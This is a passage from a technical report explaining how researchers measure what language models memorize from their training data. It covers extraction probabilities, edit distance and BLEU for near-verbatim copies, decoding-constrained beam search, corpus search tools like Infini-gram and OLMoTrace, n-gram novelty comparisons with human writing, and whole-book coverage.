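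Small details of the setup matter less. Cooper and colleagues repeated part of the experiment and noticed that the original code had left out a token that marks the start of a text. Adding it raised the maximum rate for Pythia 1B from 5.27 to 5.52 percent.

Cooper and colleagues count a 50-token suffix as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1 percent. Hayes and colleagues recommend no values for n and p, because the acceptable risk depends on the text. A credit card number that appears once in a thousand attempts could do harm, since a thief can check which output is a working number, but a stock phrase that appears as rarely would not. Hayes and colleagues suggest that an operator could estimate how many attempts an attacker could make, or limit the number of requests. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a toolkit for privacy audits, includes their measure and lets users set the number of attempts.

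### Would enough attempts extract anything?

Given enough attempts, a model might by chance produce a passage it has never seen. A test that allows half a million attempts could therefore wrongly count a chance match as memorization.

Hayes and colleagues tested this by running Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 emails from a 2007 spam collection that they treated as unseen. With 500,000 attempts and a required chance of 90 percent, the rate was 0.3 percent for the spam emails and 4.4 percent for the Enron emails. At a required chance of 10 percent, the rate for the spam emails stayed close to zero for up to 50,000 attempts. They conclude that the matches with training text were "almost surely due to memorization".

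This is good evidence that luck doesn't explain most of the matches, but the comparison is rough. Spam differs from office email, and some of the gap may come from how predictable each kind of text is.

A passage can also have a fairly high probability because it is predictable. Greedy decoding missed a passage from a Wikipedia article about the Polish village of Wygoda Sierakowska. The greedy output placed the village south-west of nearby Sierakowice, but the article has "east". The exact text had a probability of 9.74 percent. Wikipedia's articles on Polish villages follow a standard template, and a model that had learned only the template could guess the right compass direction about one time in eight. This passage is therefore weak evidence of memorization, even though a user would need only about ten attempts to get it.

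In reply to the monkey argument, Cooper and colleagues say that a model's choices depend on the preceding text and are far from random. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after the model's training, using prefixes of up to 800 tokens. Apart from the copyright notice, only one of about 62,000 passages had a probability of at least one in 10 quadrillion. At a thousand attempts a second, that passage would take about 300,000 years to appear on average. The monkey argument is true in principle if attempts are unlimited, but it is a weak objection to a threshold of one in a thousand for long passages of distinctive prose. For smaller probabilities or more predictable text, the threshold has to be based on a comparison with similar text the model has not seen. The stricter definition of extractable memorization that Cooper and colleagues proposed in 2026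 requires both this comparison and a realistic number of attempts.

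## Counting near-verbatim copies with edit distance

For the "careless people" passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B's greedy output differs from the book by only one punctuation mark. An exact-match test would count this as no copying, the same result as for unrelated text.

An exact test can miss copying when the tester's copy of the source contains an error. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* describes two such cases in a digital copy of the novel. One passage has a stray space after a dash. Llama 2 70B, a larger Meta model, generates a version of the passage without the space 77.7 percent of the time, while the exact text has a measured probability of zero. Another passage has "whe" for "when", and the model usually corrects the typo.

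To count near-verbatim copies, a tester needs a measure of how much two texts differ and a maximum difference at which one still counts as a copy of the other.

### Edit distance

The edit distance (or Levenshtein distance) between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Suppose the source is "Our old dog chased the cat" and a model outputs "Our dog chased the cat home". Deleting "old" and inserting "home" turns the source into the output, so the distance is at most two word edits.

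A computer finds the minimum number of edits by filling in a table with a column for each word of the source and a row for each word of the output. Each cell holds the edit distance between the source up to that column and the output up to that row.

| | (start) | Our | old | dog | chased | the | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(start)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **Our** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
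| **dog** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **chased** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **the** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **cat** | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **home** | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The first row and the first column just count words. Every other cell is the smallest of three numbers:

- the cell above plus one, for a word that the model inserted
- the cell to the left plus one, for a word that the model left out
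- the cell diagonally above and to the left, plus one if the two words differ

The bottom right cell contains the edit distance, 2, which is a third of the source's length. The Hamming distance, which compares the sentences position by position, would be 5 because every word after the missing "old" is one place too early.

Google's Gemma reports and Diwan and colleagues' study of VaultGemma both set the limit at 10 percent of the length, which is five edits in a 50-token suffix. Cooper and colleagues also allow five token edits. Even five edits, if spread evenly over 50 tokens, can leave no unchanged run longer than eight tokens, so a search for long exact matches would miss the copy.

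Edit distance gives every edit the same weight. Deleting "not" from a sentence adds no more to the distance than deleting a comma, and a phone number with one wrong digit can count as a near-verbatim copy even though it is useless to a caller. A percentage limit also allows more edits as texts get longer. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a 10 percent limit allows a new paragraph of about 70 words. Studies of whole books use a different measure, near-verbatim recall, which counts only long blocks that nearly match.

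### Words, tokens and characters

Edit distance also depends on the unit in which edits are counted. Virginia Woolf's novel *Orlando* quotes a passage from *Gulliver's Travels*, and Llama 2 70B can reproduce the quotation with two extra commas and a semicolon in place of a period. The extra commas use up two tokens, so the model reaches its 50-token limit before producing the last word of the target suffix. The distance is therefore five tokens, even though the model made only three punctuation changes.

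Five tokens out of 50 is exactly 10 percent, so the passage just passes. In characters, the distance is 9 out of 168, or about 5 percent. In words, with punctuation attached to the word before it, the distance is 4 out of 33, or about 12 percent, and the passage fails. So two studies that report a "10 percent edit distance" may count different passages as copies.

Tokens are convenient for testing a single model because the model generates text in tokens and the tester can set how many. But different models split the same text into different tokens, so characters or words are better for comparing models.

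### BLEU and ROUGE-L

Some studies use measures from other branches of language research. BLEU comes from machine translation, where researchers use it to compare a computer's translation with a human one. It starts with four shares, p₁ to p₄: the share of the output's single words that also occur in the source, and the same for its runs of two, three and four words. The score combines them:

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

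The factor b penalizes short outputs. It is 1 if the output is at least as long as the source, and less than 1 otherwise. For the two sentences about the dog, the shares are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3, which gives a BLEU score of 0.54, compared with 1 for a perfect copy.

ROUGE-L comes from research on automatic summaries. It uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come in between. For the dog sentences, that sequence is "Our dog chased the cat", five of the six words in each text, so ROUGE-L is 0.83.

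BLEU and ROUGE-L can differ greatly from edit distance when a model changes the order of the text. Suppose a source consists of two sentences of 25 words each, with no repeated words, and a model copies both sentences but swaps them. The edit distance is 50 words, or 100 percent of the length, which would normally mean that the model copied nothing. ROUGE-L is 0.5, because only one of the two sentences can be part of the common sequence. BLEU is 0.97, because nearly every run of up to four words is intact, and this score is the closest of the three to how a reader would judge the copying.

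None of the three can reliably detect a paraphrase, which can follow its source closely and share few of its words.

### Why blocking exact copies isn't enough

*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) made the main case for counting near-copies. Earlier work had already allowed for small edit distances, but this paper showed what goes wrong if a developer looks only for exact copies.

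One filter for GPT-Neo checks each token before the model outputs it. If the token would complete a run of ten tokens that occurs at least ten times in the training corpus, the filter blocks it and the model has to choose another. The model therefore can't copy more than nine tokens in a row from frequent training text. With the filter on, the models still produced passages that a person would see as copies, with altered spelling, punctuation or spacing, or with "&" in place of "and". A commercial coding assistant's filter for exact matches also let near-copies through.

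The filter reduced copying. It lowered the similarity between outputs and sources most for text that occurs many times in the corpus, and hardly changed outputs that weren't copies to begin with. But the average BLEU score on the test passages stayed at about 0.6 for all model sizes.

Ippolito and colleagues also repeated the standard 50-token test without the filter, counting a passage as memorized if its BLEU score was above 0.75. In the worst case, this doubled the number of memorized passages. They chose 0.75 by reading examples and warn that it can both overcount and undercount. For example, a human judge might not see every passage above the threshold as a copy.

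### The probability of any near-copy

Under greedy decoding, allowing for small differences costs almost nothing, because there is only one output to compare with the source. Sampling is harder, because a model can produce many different near-copies of the same passage. The *near-verbatim extraction probability* is the chance that one attempt produces any of them. It is the sum of the probabilities of all continuations within the limit:

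P(near-copy | prefix) = Σ P(v | prefix), over every continuation v whose edit distance from the target suffix is at most the limit

For the "careless people" passage, Cooper and colleagues list a third continuation besides the exact text and the version with the ellipsis. It is two edits from the book's text and has a probability of 6.71 percent. Together the three have a probability of 35.79 percent, compared with 14.31 percent for the exact text alone. By the formula in the previous section, a 95 percent chance of getting the exact text at least once takes 20 attempts, compared with 7 for getting any of the three.

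These are only three of the possible near-copies, and there are too many to add up. Llama 1 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so replacing one token of a 50-token suffix gives about 1.6 million variants. Replacing up to two gives more than a trillion, and replacing up to five gives about 7 × 10²⁸. Insertions and deletions add more. Each variant would need its own computation, and nearly all of them would be absurd text, such as a famous sentence with "jazz" in place of "the".

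An alternative is to generate many continuations and count the near-copies. A reliable estimate of the probability p of a near-copy takes far more attempts than getting the first one, because a single near-copy gives little information about p. The standard error after M attempts is √(p(1 − p)/M). If p is 0.1 percent, reducing this error to a tenth of p takes about 100,000 attempts per passage. In a trial with Llama 2 7B on a *Gatsby* passage where p was about 1 percent, the margin of error after 30 attempts still ran from zero to more than 10 percent.

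### Searching for the likeliest continuations

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* introduces a cheaper method. Beam search is an old technique for finding probable continuations by following several at once. The new version uses the token probabilities that apply under the chosen sampling method. With k set to 40, it works like this:

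1. Starting from the prefix, keep the 20 most probable next tokens.
2. Extend each of these 20 partial continuations by each of its 40 most probable next tokens. This gives 800 candidates. Keep the 20 most probable.
3. Repeat until the continuations are 50 tokens long, and keep all 800 candidates from the last step.
4. Compare each candidate with the target suffix, and add up the probabilities of those within the limit.

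The total is a lower bound on the near-verbatim extraction probability, because each probability in the sum is exact but the search can miss near-copies. The search needs about as much computation as generating 20 continuations.

The method works because a memorized passage stays near the top of the model's rankings. If a 50-token continuation has a probability of at least 0.1 percent, no more than nine of its tokens can have a probability of one half or less, so at least 41 must be the model's most probable next token. The search can't drop a continuation with a probability above 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. It would do so only if at least 20 others were at least as probable at some step, and the 21 probabilities would then add up to more than 100 percent. All three *Gatsby* continuations are above this level.

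In the trial with Llama 2 7B, the lower bound was 89 percent of the estimate from 10,000 samples. For the "careless people" passage, the search found near-copies with a total probability of at least 71.6 percent, five times that of the exact text. A user would therefore need at most three attempts for a 95 percent chance of getting a near-copy.

A refined version uses the edit distance table during the search. Each new token adds a row to the table, and the smallest number in a row is never lower than the smallest number in the row above. Once every number in a row is over the limit, no ending can bring the distance within the limit, so the search can drop that continuation and consider another in its place.

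The bound isn't always tight. For the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the basic search found only 88 percent of the passages that teacher forcing identified as exact copies. Keeping 40 continuations instead of 20 helps only a little. In a test with Llama 2 70B on *Winnie the Pooh*, it raised the number of extracted passages from 962 to 988 and nearly doubled the running time.

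### Results by model

The table compares three ways of counting, all with 50-token prefixes and suffixes. The first results column uses the standard greedy test. The second counts passages whose exact text has an extraction probability of at least 0.1 percent. The third counts passages whose near-copies, within five token edits, have a combined extraction probability of at least 0.1 percent, and its figures are lower bounds.

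| Model and text | Exact, greedy | Exact, sampling | Near-verbatim, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B, Wikipedia | 0.33% | 1.02% | 1.88% |
| OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia | 0.61% | 1.61% | 2.57% |
| Pythia 12B, Enron emails | 3.84% | 6.52% | 7.80% |
| Llama 2 7B, *The Great Gatsby* | 0.47% | 1.21% | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 13B, *The Great Gatsby* | 0.79% | 2.46% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, *The Great Gatsby* | 7.24% | 20.91% | 32.3% |

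For Llama 2 70B, the greedy test finds less than a quarter of the *Gatsby* passages that the near-verbatim test finds. About 1,600 of the 4,324 passages in the last row count only because of near-copies. Their average near-verbatim probability is 8.6 percent, 86 times the threshold.

No fixed factor converts exact rates into near-verbatim ones, because the exact text's share of the near-verbatim probability varies widely. That share was 62 percent for the typical Enron email that Pythia 12B had memorized, 28 percent for Llama 2 7B on *Gatsby*, and 0.03 percent for OLMo 2 7B on Wikipedia.

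Model size doesn't have a consistent effect on this share either. Larger Pythia models put more of the probability on the exact email, while larger Llama 2 models spread it over more variants of *Gatsby*. One possible reason is that Llama 2 trained on several slightly different editions of the novel. The larger models also reproduce many more passages, but they reproduce most of the new ones only approximately.

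Near-copies also matter when a developer fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, on computer code and on chatbot conversations. They then ran the greedy 50-token test on the training passages. When they counted every output with a BLEU score of at least 0.75 as memorized, they found about three times as many memorized passages as under exact matching. The rates were 7.2 percent for code and 1.9 percent for conversations.

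Some of this increase may not come from fine-tuning. Borkar and colleagues excluded passages that the original model could already complete exactly. But they found that among the remaining passages on which it had a very low error, there were many it could complete almost exactly. A near-copy after fine-tuning is therefore weaker evidence that fine-tuning caused it, unless the tester first runs the same near-verbatim test on the original model.

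### How the limit changes the rate

Even the smallest tolerance can raise the count substantially. At the 0.1 percent threshold, Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce 5,643 of about 34,000 overlapping passages from *Pride and Prejudice* exactly. Allowing a single token edit raised this to 7,132, or 26 percent more.

The choice of measure matters too. Using the basic search on 6,152 passages from *Winnie the Pooh*, Cooper and colleagues compared three ways of counting for Llama 2 70B:

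| What counts as a copy | Passages extracted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 624 | 10.1% |
| Up to 5 token edits | 895 | 14.5% |
| BLEU of at least 0.75 | 1,012 | 16.5% |

Edit distance and BLEU both counted 889 passages as near-copies. BLEU alone counted another 123, mostly because changes in line breaks and punctuation had pushed the edit distance above five. Edit distance alone counted six, including some with made-up words that the model had capitalized differently. Such small changes can break enough four-word runs to lower the BLEU score a lot. The researchers read the passages that only one measure had counted and judged all of them to be near-copies, so each measure had missed real copying.

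*Are Samples Extracted From Large Language Models Memorized?*, a workshop paper, argues that testers choose many of their settings arbitrarily and that these choices strongly affect the reported rates. It finds that tests that find more copies also tend to have higher false positive rates, meaning they more often count text as memorized when it isn't. At an equal false positive rate, some methods that need more compute extract less than simple ones.

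Cooper and colleagues tested the five-edit limit on text the models shouldn't have seen. It produced no matches in about 10,000 passages from a book published in 2025 or in 2,000 emails. It flagged five of 5,000 new Wikipedia articles, but all five contained older text, such as a standard description of Philippine provincial elections that appears on about 80 pages. These results support the limit for 50-token passages of ordinary prose, but a looser limit or a shorter passage would need its own check.

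A search with a limit of five edits also gives the counts for every smaller limit, and misses only about 1 to 2 percent of the passages that a separate search for each limit would find. Testers could therefore report the rate at every limit from zero to five with almost no extra work, and readers could then compare the results with studies that use a different limit.

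## Searching for a model's output in its training corpus

An editor who has a finished report but no known source can't use edit distance or extraction probability, so they have to search the training corpus for the report's wording.

### Counting shared n-grams

The *n-gram overlap* between a text and a corpus is the share of the text's n-grams (runs of n words or tokens) that also occur in the corpus, and the *n-gram novelty* is the share that don't. Suppose a model writes "She opened the door and walked out into the cold morning rain", and its training corpus consists of two sentences:

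- He opened the door and walked out into the garden.
- They stood in the cold morning air.

The model's sentence has twelve words, which make ten 3-grams. The first corpus sentence contains six of them, from "opened the door" to "out into the", and the second contains "the cold morning". The other three ("She opened the", "into the cold" and "cold morning rain") don't occur in the corpus, so the 3-gram overlap is 70 percent. Of the seven 6-grams, only the three within "opened the door and walked out into the" occur in the corpus, so the 6-gram overlap is 43 percent.

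Repeating the count for every n gives the *novelty curve*:

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-grams in the sentence | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Not in the corpus | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Novelty | 17% | 18% | 30% | 44% | 50% | 57% | 67% | 80% | 100% |

The curve never falls as n grows, because a long run can occur in the corpus only if all its shorter parts do. If a text contains a long copied passage, the curve stays below 100 percent even for large n.

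Some studies report the share of words that lie inside a matching n-gram instead of the share of n-grams that match. Eight of the twelve words lie inside a matching 6-gram, so the overlap rate is 67 percent by this measure, although only 43 percent of the 6-grams match. Percentages from studies that use different measures aren't comparable.

Short n-gram matches are weak evidence of copying, because most short runs in new prose have appeared somewhere before. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Infini-gram* using human writing from the Pile's held-out validation set, after removing training documents that overlapped heavily with it. For more than 90 percent of validation tokens, at least the four preceding tokens appeared as an unbroken run somewhere in the remaining 360 billion training tokens. The longest such run had a median length of six tokens.

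### How a suffix array finds any string

Reading through trillions of tokens for every search would take far too long, so search tools sort the corpus in advance. A suffix is everything from one position in a text to its end. The text "the cat sat on the mat" has six suffixes, one for each word. In alphabetical order they are:

| Suffix | Starts at word |
|---|---|
| cat sat on the mat | 2 |
| mat | 6 |
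| on the mat | 4 |
| sat on the mat | 3 |
| the cat sat on the mat | 1 |
| the mat | 5 |

The suffix array is the right-hand column: 2, 6, 4, 3, 1, 5. The computer stores only these numbers and the original text, since each number shows where to start reading.

Suffixes that begin with the same words are next to each other in the list, like the two that begin with "the". To find a phrase, the computer looks at the middle of the list, works out which half the phrase must be in, and repeats the step on that half. A trillion tokens take about 40 steps. The positions of the first and last suffixes that begin with the phrase also show how often it occurs.

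Liu and colleagues built Infini-gram, a search engine whose index uses seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its place in the suffix array. Indexing a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one large computer and 10 terabytes of disk space. The engine then counted the occurrences of a phrase of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average. Liu and colleagues indexed four public corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens.

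OLMoTrace, the tool that searches the training data of the OLMo models, uses an extended version of infini-gram. It can find the longest match from any starting point with a single lookup. If a reply contains "the mat was red", the toy corpus above has no such phrase, but its place in the sorted list would be just after "the mat". The longest match must be with one of the two neighbors of that place, so the tool compares only those. *OLMoTrace* describes five steps:

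1. Find the longest matching run from every position in the reply, and drop runs that lie inside longer ones. A run can't continue past the end of a sentence or line.
2. Multiply together the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each run, and keep the runs with the lowest products. These tend to be long and contain rare words. The tool keeps about one run for every 20 tokens of the reply.
3. Retrieve up to ten training documents that contain each run.
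4. Merge runs that overlap, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their wording fits the prompt and the whole reply, and highlight the runs in the reply.

For OLMo 2 32B, OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, including the examples from the later training stages. In a test on 98 conversations, with replies averaging 458 tokens, the search took about four and a half seconds per reply. When the model wrote a Tolkien-style story, OLMoTrace highlighted "I'm going on an adventure" and showed hobbit fan fiction containing the same words.

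The highlights guide readers but don't measure how much of a reply is copied, because the second step hides many matches and the sentence rule splits a copied paragraph into separate runs. Calculating an overlap rate requires all the matches, including those that cross sentence boundaries.

### Comparing models with human writers

People reuse phrases too, so a model's overlap with its training data is hard to interpret without the same measurement for human writing. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, made an early comparison using GPT-2 and three smaller models trained on Wikipedia articles. They gave each model 1,000 openings from text held back from training and compared its continuations with the human originals. In the Wikipedia models' text, 17 to 22 percent of 3-grams did not appear in the training data, compared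 with 31 percent in the human text. Sequences longer than about six words were new more often in the models' text than in the human text.

Despite this average, GPT-2 sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words. All three models trained on Wikipedia produced the same 100-word passage from articles about the Boat Race, a yearly rowing contest. The passage occurred 56 times in their training data.

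In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) got the opposite result for long n-grams. Their search tool, Rusty-DAWG, replaces the suffix array with a network of states that it follows one token at a time. Search time doesn't grow with the corpus, but the index takes 29 bytes per token. They generated 500 documents of 1,000 tokens with Pythia 12B and searched for every n-gram in the Pile. Of the model's 10-grams, 93 percent were new, compared with 98 percent in human text from Reddit and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete. Of the 2-grams, however, 8 percent were new in the model's text and 5 percent in the human text. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of the model's 10-grams that were new fell to 71 percent.

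The choice of human text may explain part of the disagreement. Merrill and colleagues also used the Pile's validation set as a baseline, as McCoy and colleagues had done with their corpora. A quarter of the validation documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training set, and 2.4 percent matched it for all 1,000 tokens. Pythia's text looked more novel than this baseline at every length because so much of the supposedly unseen human text duplicated training text. Human text written after the corpus was collected is a safer baseline.

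In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) reduced the novelty curve to one number, the Creativity Index. For each n, they computed the share of words that lie in no matching run of n or more words, then added the shares over a range of n. In the sentence about the door, this share is 17 percent for n = 3, 33 percent for n = 6 and 100 percent for n = 9. A higher index means less of the text occurs in the corpus.

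Lu and colleagues had five models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat, write passages of novels, poems and speeches from an opening sentence. They then searched for these passages in RedPajama, a collection of 900 million web documents. The index was 52 percent higher for human novels than for the models' novels, 31 percent higher for poems and 115 percent higher for speeches. But the human texts came from professional writers and famous speakers, so the gap doesn't apply to average human writing. Lu and colleagues also removed documents that copied or quoted the older human texts, because otherwise a famous novel would match itself and score zero. This removal also meant that the human texts had a smaller corpus to match.

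Results were less consistent in a newer comparison, *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested OLMo and Pythia models on 250 prompts from each of three tasks and searched for the output in the models' own training data. For lines of poetry, 41 percent of OLMo 7B's 5-grams were new, compared with 36 percent for the human references. For solutions to practical problems with household objects, 52 percent of the model's 5-grams were new, compared with 60 percent for the humans. The paper concludes that model text is less novel than human text, but its novelty score combines new n-grams with a quality rating from GPT-4o. Neither model nor human text consistently had a higher share of new n-grams.

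These studies also differ on whether turning a base model into a chat model makes it copy more. Lu and colleagues found that training on human preferences lowered the Creativity Index by 30 percent on average. Padmakumar and colleagues found the opposite for OLMo 7B, where the share of new 5-grams in poetry rose from 41 percent in the base version to 71 percent in the chat version. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they searched the model's own training data instead of general web text.

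The results in *ParaPO* make it unlikely that this is the whole explanation. The paper compared Llama 3.1 8B with Tulu 3 8B, a chat model built from it, by searching for both models' writing in the Pile, an outside corpus for them. The chat model still had less long overlap. The table gives the overlap in percent before and after a further training step, also called ParaPO, that teaches a model to copy less.

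| Model | Stories, 5-grams | Stories, 11-grams | Poems, 11-grams | Speeches, 11-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.0 | 17.3 | 12.4 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with ParaPO | 98.4 | 14.0 | 11.9 | 13.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 97.4 | 7.5 | 1.8 | 16.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B with ParaPO | 97.0 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 10.6 |

ParaPO halved the 11-gram overlap for Tulu's stories but lowered the 5-gram overlap by less than half a percentage point, so a reader who looked only at the 5-gram column would think nothing had changed.

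ParaPO selects, from a million documents, the 16,000 passages that the model continues most faithfully. A larger model paraphrases each passage, and further training teaches the first model to prefer the paraphrase to the original. This also reduces copying that users want. Llama could reproduce the opening of a requested book or poem in 26.5 percent of cases before the training and 1.5 percent after it. A variant for Tulu adds an instruction that either permits or forbids copying. With permission, Tulu reproduced the openings in 27.5 percent of cases, close to the 28 percent before training. Without permission, it did so in 10.5 percent.

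A high n-gram novelty score isn't a sign of good writing. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, collected 8,618 judgments from 26 professional writers on expressions in human and AI-written fiction. They defined an expression as creative if it was original and also made sense, both alone and in context. About 91 percent of the expressions in the top quarter for novelty didn't meet this definition, including "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which GPT-5 wrote.

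### Stock phrases, licenses, quotations and altered words

A stock phrase such as "at the end of the day" matches thousands of unrelated documents. Setting a higher n removes most such matches. Among the remaining matches, a run of twelve words that occurs in a single document deserves more attention than one that occurs in ten thousand.

Raising n doesn't filter out legal boilerplate. Pythia 12B produced a run of 64 tokens from the Apache software license, which occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. The run is longer than the usual 50-token threshold, and the model very probably memorized it. But licenses are supposed to have standard wording, so this match is no reason to doubt the originality of the rest of the text. A checker should list boilerplate separately, because a few pages of it can account for most of the measured overlap.

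Properly quoted passages also match, because the search compares only the words and ignores quotation marks and attribution. The checker can remove attributed quotations before computing the overlap and search for them separately. A match confirms a quotation's wording. If a supposed quotation from a well-known book has no match, the model may have altered or invented it. Quotations can also come from the user, so Aerni and colleagues subtract from each match the longest string it shares with the prompt.

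Exact search does worst when the model changes a few words. Suppose it copies a page of 1,000 words but replaces every tenth word, and none of the new combinations occur in the corpus. The unchanged runs are nine words long, so the overlap is 70 percent for 3-grams, 40 percent for 6-grams, 10 percent for 9-grams and zero for anything longer. An 11-gram test would therefore classify the page as entirely new. A checker who had the source would measure an edit distance of 10 percent and count the page as a near-verbatim copy under the usual limit.

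*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool that also finds passages where words have been replaced by similar ones, or where a word has been added or left out. To keep the number of variants manageable, the tool builds them up one word at a time and drops each one as soon as its beginning doesn't occur in the corpus. It searched 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds for 95 percent of test queries, which were up to ten tokens long.

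Yoneda and colleagues used a new search tool to check whether 2,564 questions from AI tests had leaked into a training corpus. Exact search flagged 338 questions, and the new tool flagged another 36. The researchers read these 36 and confirmed that 29 had leaked. For 18 of them, the corpus had nearly the same wording, and for the other 11 it had the same problem with substitutions such as different numbers. The tool compares single words, so it doesn't match "U.S." with "United States".

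The same problem arises when a model copies code but renames the variables. The system in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo et al., 2026) first uses a neural network to pick the 100 files most similar to a code fragment, then ranks them by how many short character sequences they share with it. The tests used excerpts from known files, with some names replaced by random strings, so they don't show how well the system works on code that a model wrote.

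### What a match is evidence of

An exact match shows that the wording exists in the corpus and, if the corpus is the model's complete training data, that the model could have learned it there. It doesn't show that the matching document caused the output, and *OLMoTrace* warns against treating its results as causes or citations. Lu and colleagues note that the same fragment may occur in many training documents, including some outside the corpus they searched.

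Output can also match the training corpus without memorization. A chatbot may repeat the prompt, complete predictable text, or copy from a web page it looked up while answering. A match with a recent web page may also occur because someone published a chatbot's reply and a later crawl collected it.

To show that one document caused an output, a researcher would have to estimate how the output would change without that document in the training data. Influence functions estimate this change for small models, but they need too much computation for training sets of trillions of tokens.

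The pattern of matches can still make one source more likely than another. Lu and colleagues found that matches in model text were concentrated in fewer documents than matches in human text. When they counted close paraphrases as well as exact matches, about 13 documents were enough to cover half of a typical model text, compared with 41 for a human one. If ten long runs of words in a report all match the same rare article, in the same order, that article or a copy of it is probably the source. This is much stronger evidence than ten runs that match ten unrelated pages.

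### When the corpus is secret

For most commercial models, anyone checking an output can only search a substitute for the training data. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made 46 terabytes of text searchable, including the Pile and three snapshots of the public web from January to March 2025. Its index compresses the text and stores only part of the suffix array, so it is 44 percent of the size of the original text. This slows searches, and a query of 1,000 characters can take 25 seconds. Anyone can use the index through a web page.

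Substitute collections like this miss private and newer sources, so a newer model can appear more original just because the collection is out of date. The collection Aerni and colleagues searched ended in March 2022, before the training cutoffs of the models they tested.

For GPT-4, Lu and colleagues instead had three open models with similar training cutoffs continue 150,000 sentences from the web, and used the continuations as the corpus. The index for human writing was 30 percent higher than the index for GPT-4's. This shows that GPT-4's text resembles other models' text more than professional authors' writing does, but the comparison can't identify a copied source, because the corpus contains no original documents.

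A full search is practical for a forty-page report of about 16,000 words. The method Lu and colleagues use starts with a short run of words and adds one word at a time until the run no longer matches. It then drops the first word and continues from the same end point, so it needs at most two lookups per word. For this report, that is at most 32,000 lookups, which take about eleven minutes with infini-gram. An editor can then remove attributed quotations and boilerplate, sort the remaining matches by length and rarity, and read the longest ones next to their sources. Running the same search on a few human-written reports of the same kind, all newer than the corpus, would show how much overlap to expect without copying.

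## Reproducing long passages and whole books

A 50-token test shows whether a model can continue a passage for about 37 words. Authors, publishers and courts usually want to know how much of a particular book a model has memorized, and whether anyone could extract a chapter or the whole book from it.

A model can have a low average memorization rate across a collection of books and still have memorized almost all of one of them. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce only about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used as training data. But when Cooper and colleagues tested George Orwell's *1984* from end to end, they found that the same model had memorized almost all of it.

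The 50-token test also gives the model the true text before every suffix. A model might pass the test on every page of a novel and still diverge from the book after a few paragraphs if it had to continue from its own output. Testers can't solve this just by lengthening the suffix, because exact copies become less likely as the suffix gets longer.

### Sliding a window through a book

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3. They picked 100 of the books at random. The other 100 included famous novels, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

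For each book, they took the first 100 tokens and computed the probability of extracting the last 50 given the first 50. They then moved the window forward ten characters and repeated this to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby*, at 270,870 characters, yields about 27,000 windows. They overlapped the windows because outsiders rarely know where a developer's software split a book for training, and a passage that isn't extractable from one starting point may be extractable from another a few words away.

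*Coverage* is the share of a book's characters that lie in at least one suffix whose extraction probability reaches a threshold, usually 0.1 percent. Suppose a book has 1,000 characters and only two suffixes reach the threshold, one running from character 201 to 400 and the other from 351 to 550. Overlapping text counts once, so the two suffixes cover 350 characters, or 35 percent of the book.

Coverage is therefore a generous measure in one way. A 50-token suffix is around 200 characters long, so each character lies in about 20 suffixes, and only one of them has to pass. Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. For Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it is 96.3 percent at a threshold of 0.1 percent, 90.9 percent at 1 percent, 75.4 percent at 10 percent and 43.3 percent at 50 percent. Nearly all of the book counts as extractable at the lowest threshold, but a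 user who entered the right 50 tokens would have at least an even chance of getting the next 50 for less than half of it.

Coverage is a strict measure in that it counts only exact text and usually relies on a short prefix. When the researchers lengthened the prefix from 50 to 800 tokens, coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5 percent to nearly 80 percent. The gains shrank as the prefixes grew, and for some books coverage rose little at any prefix length.

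### Differences between books

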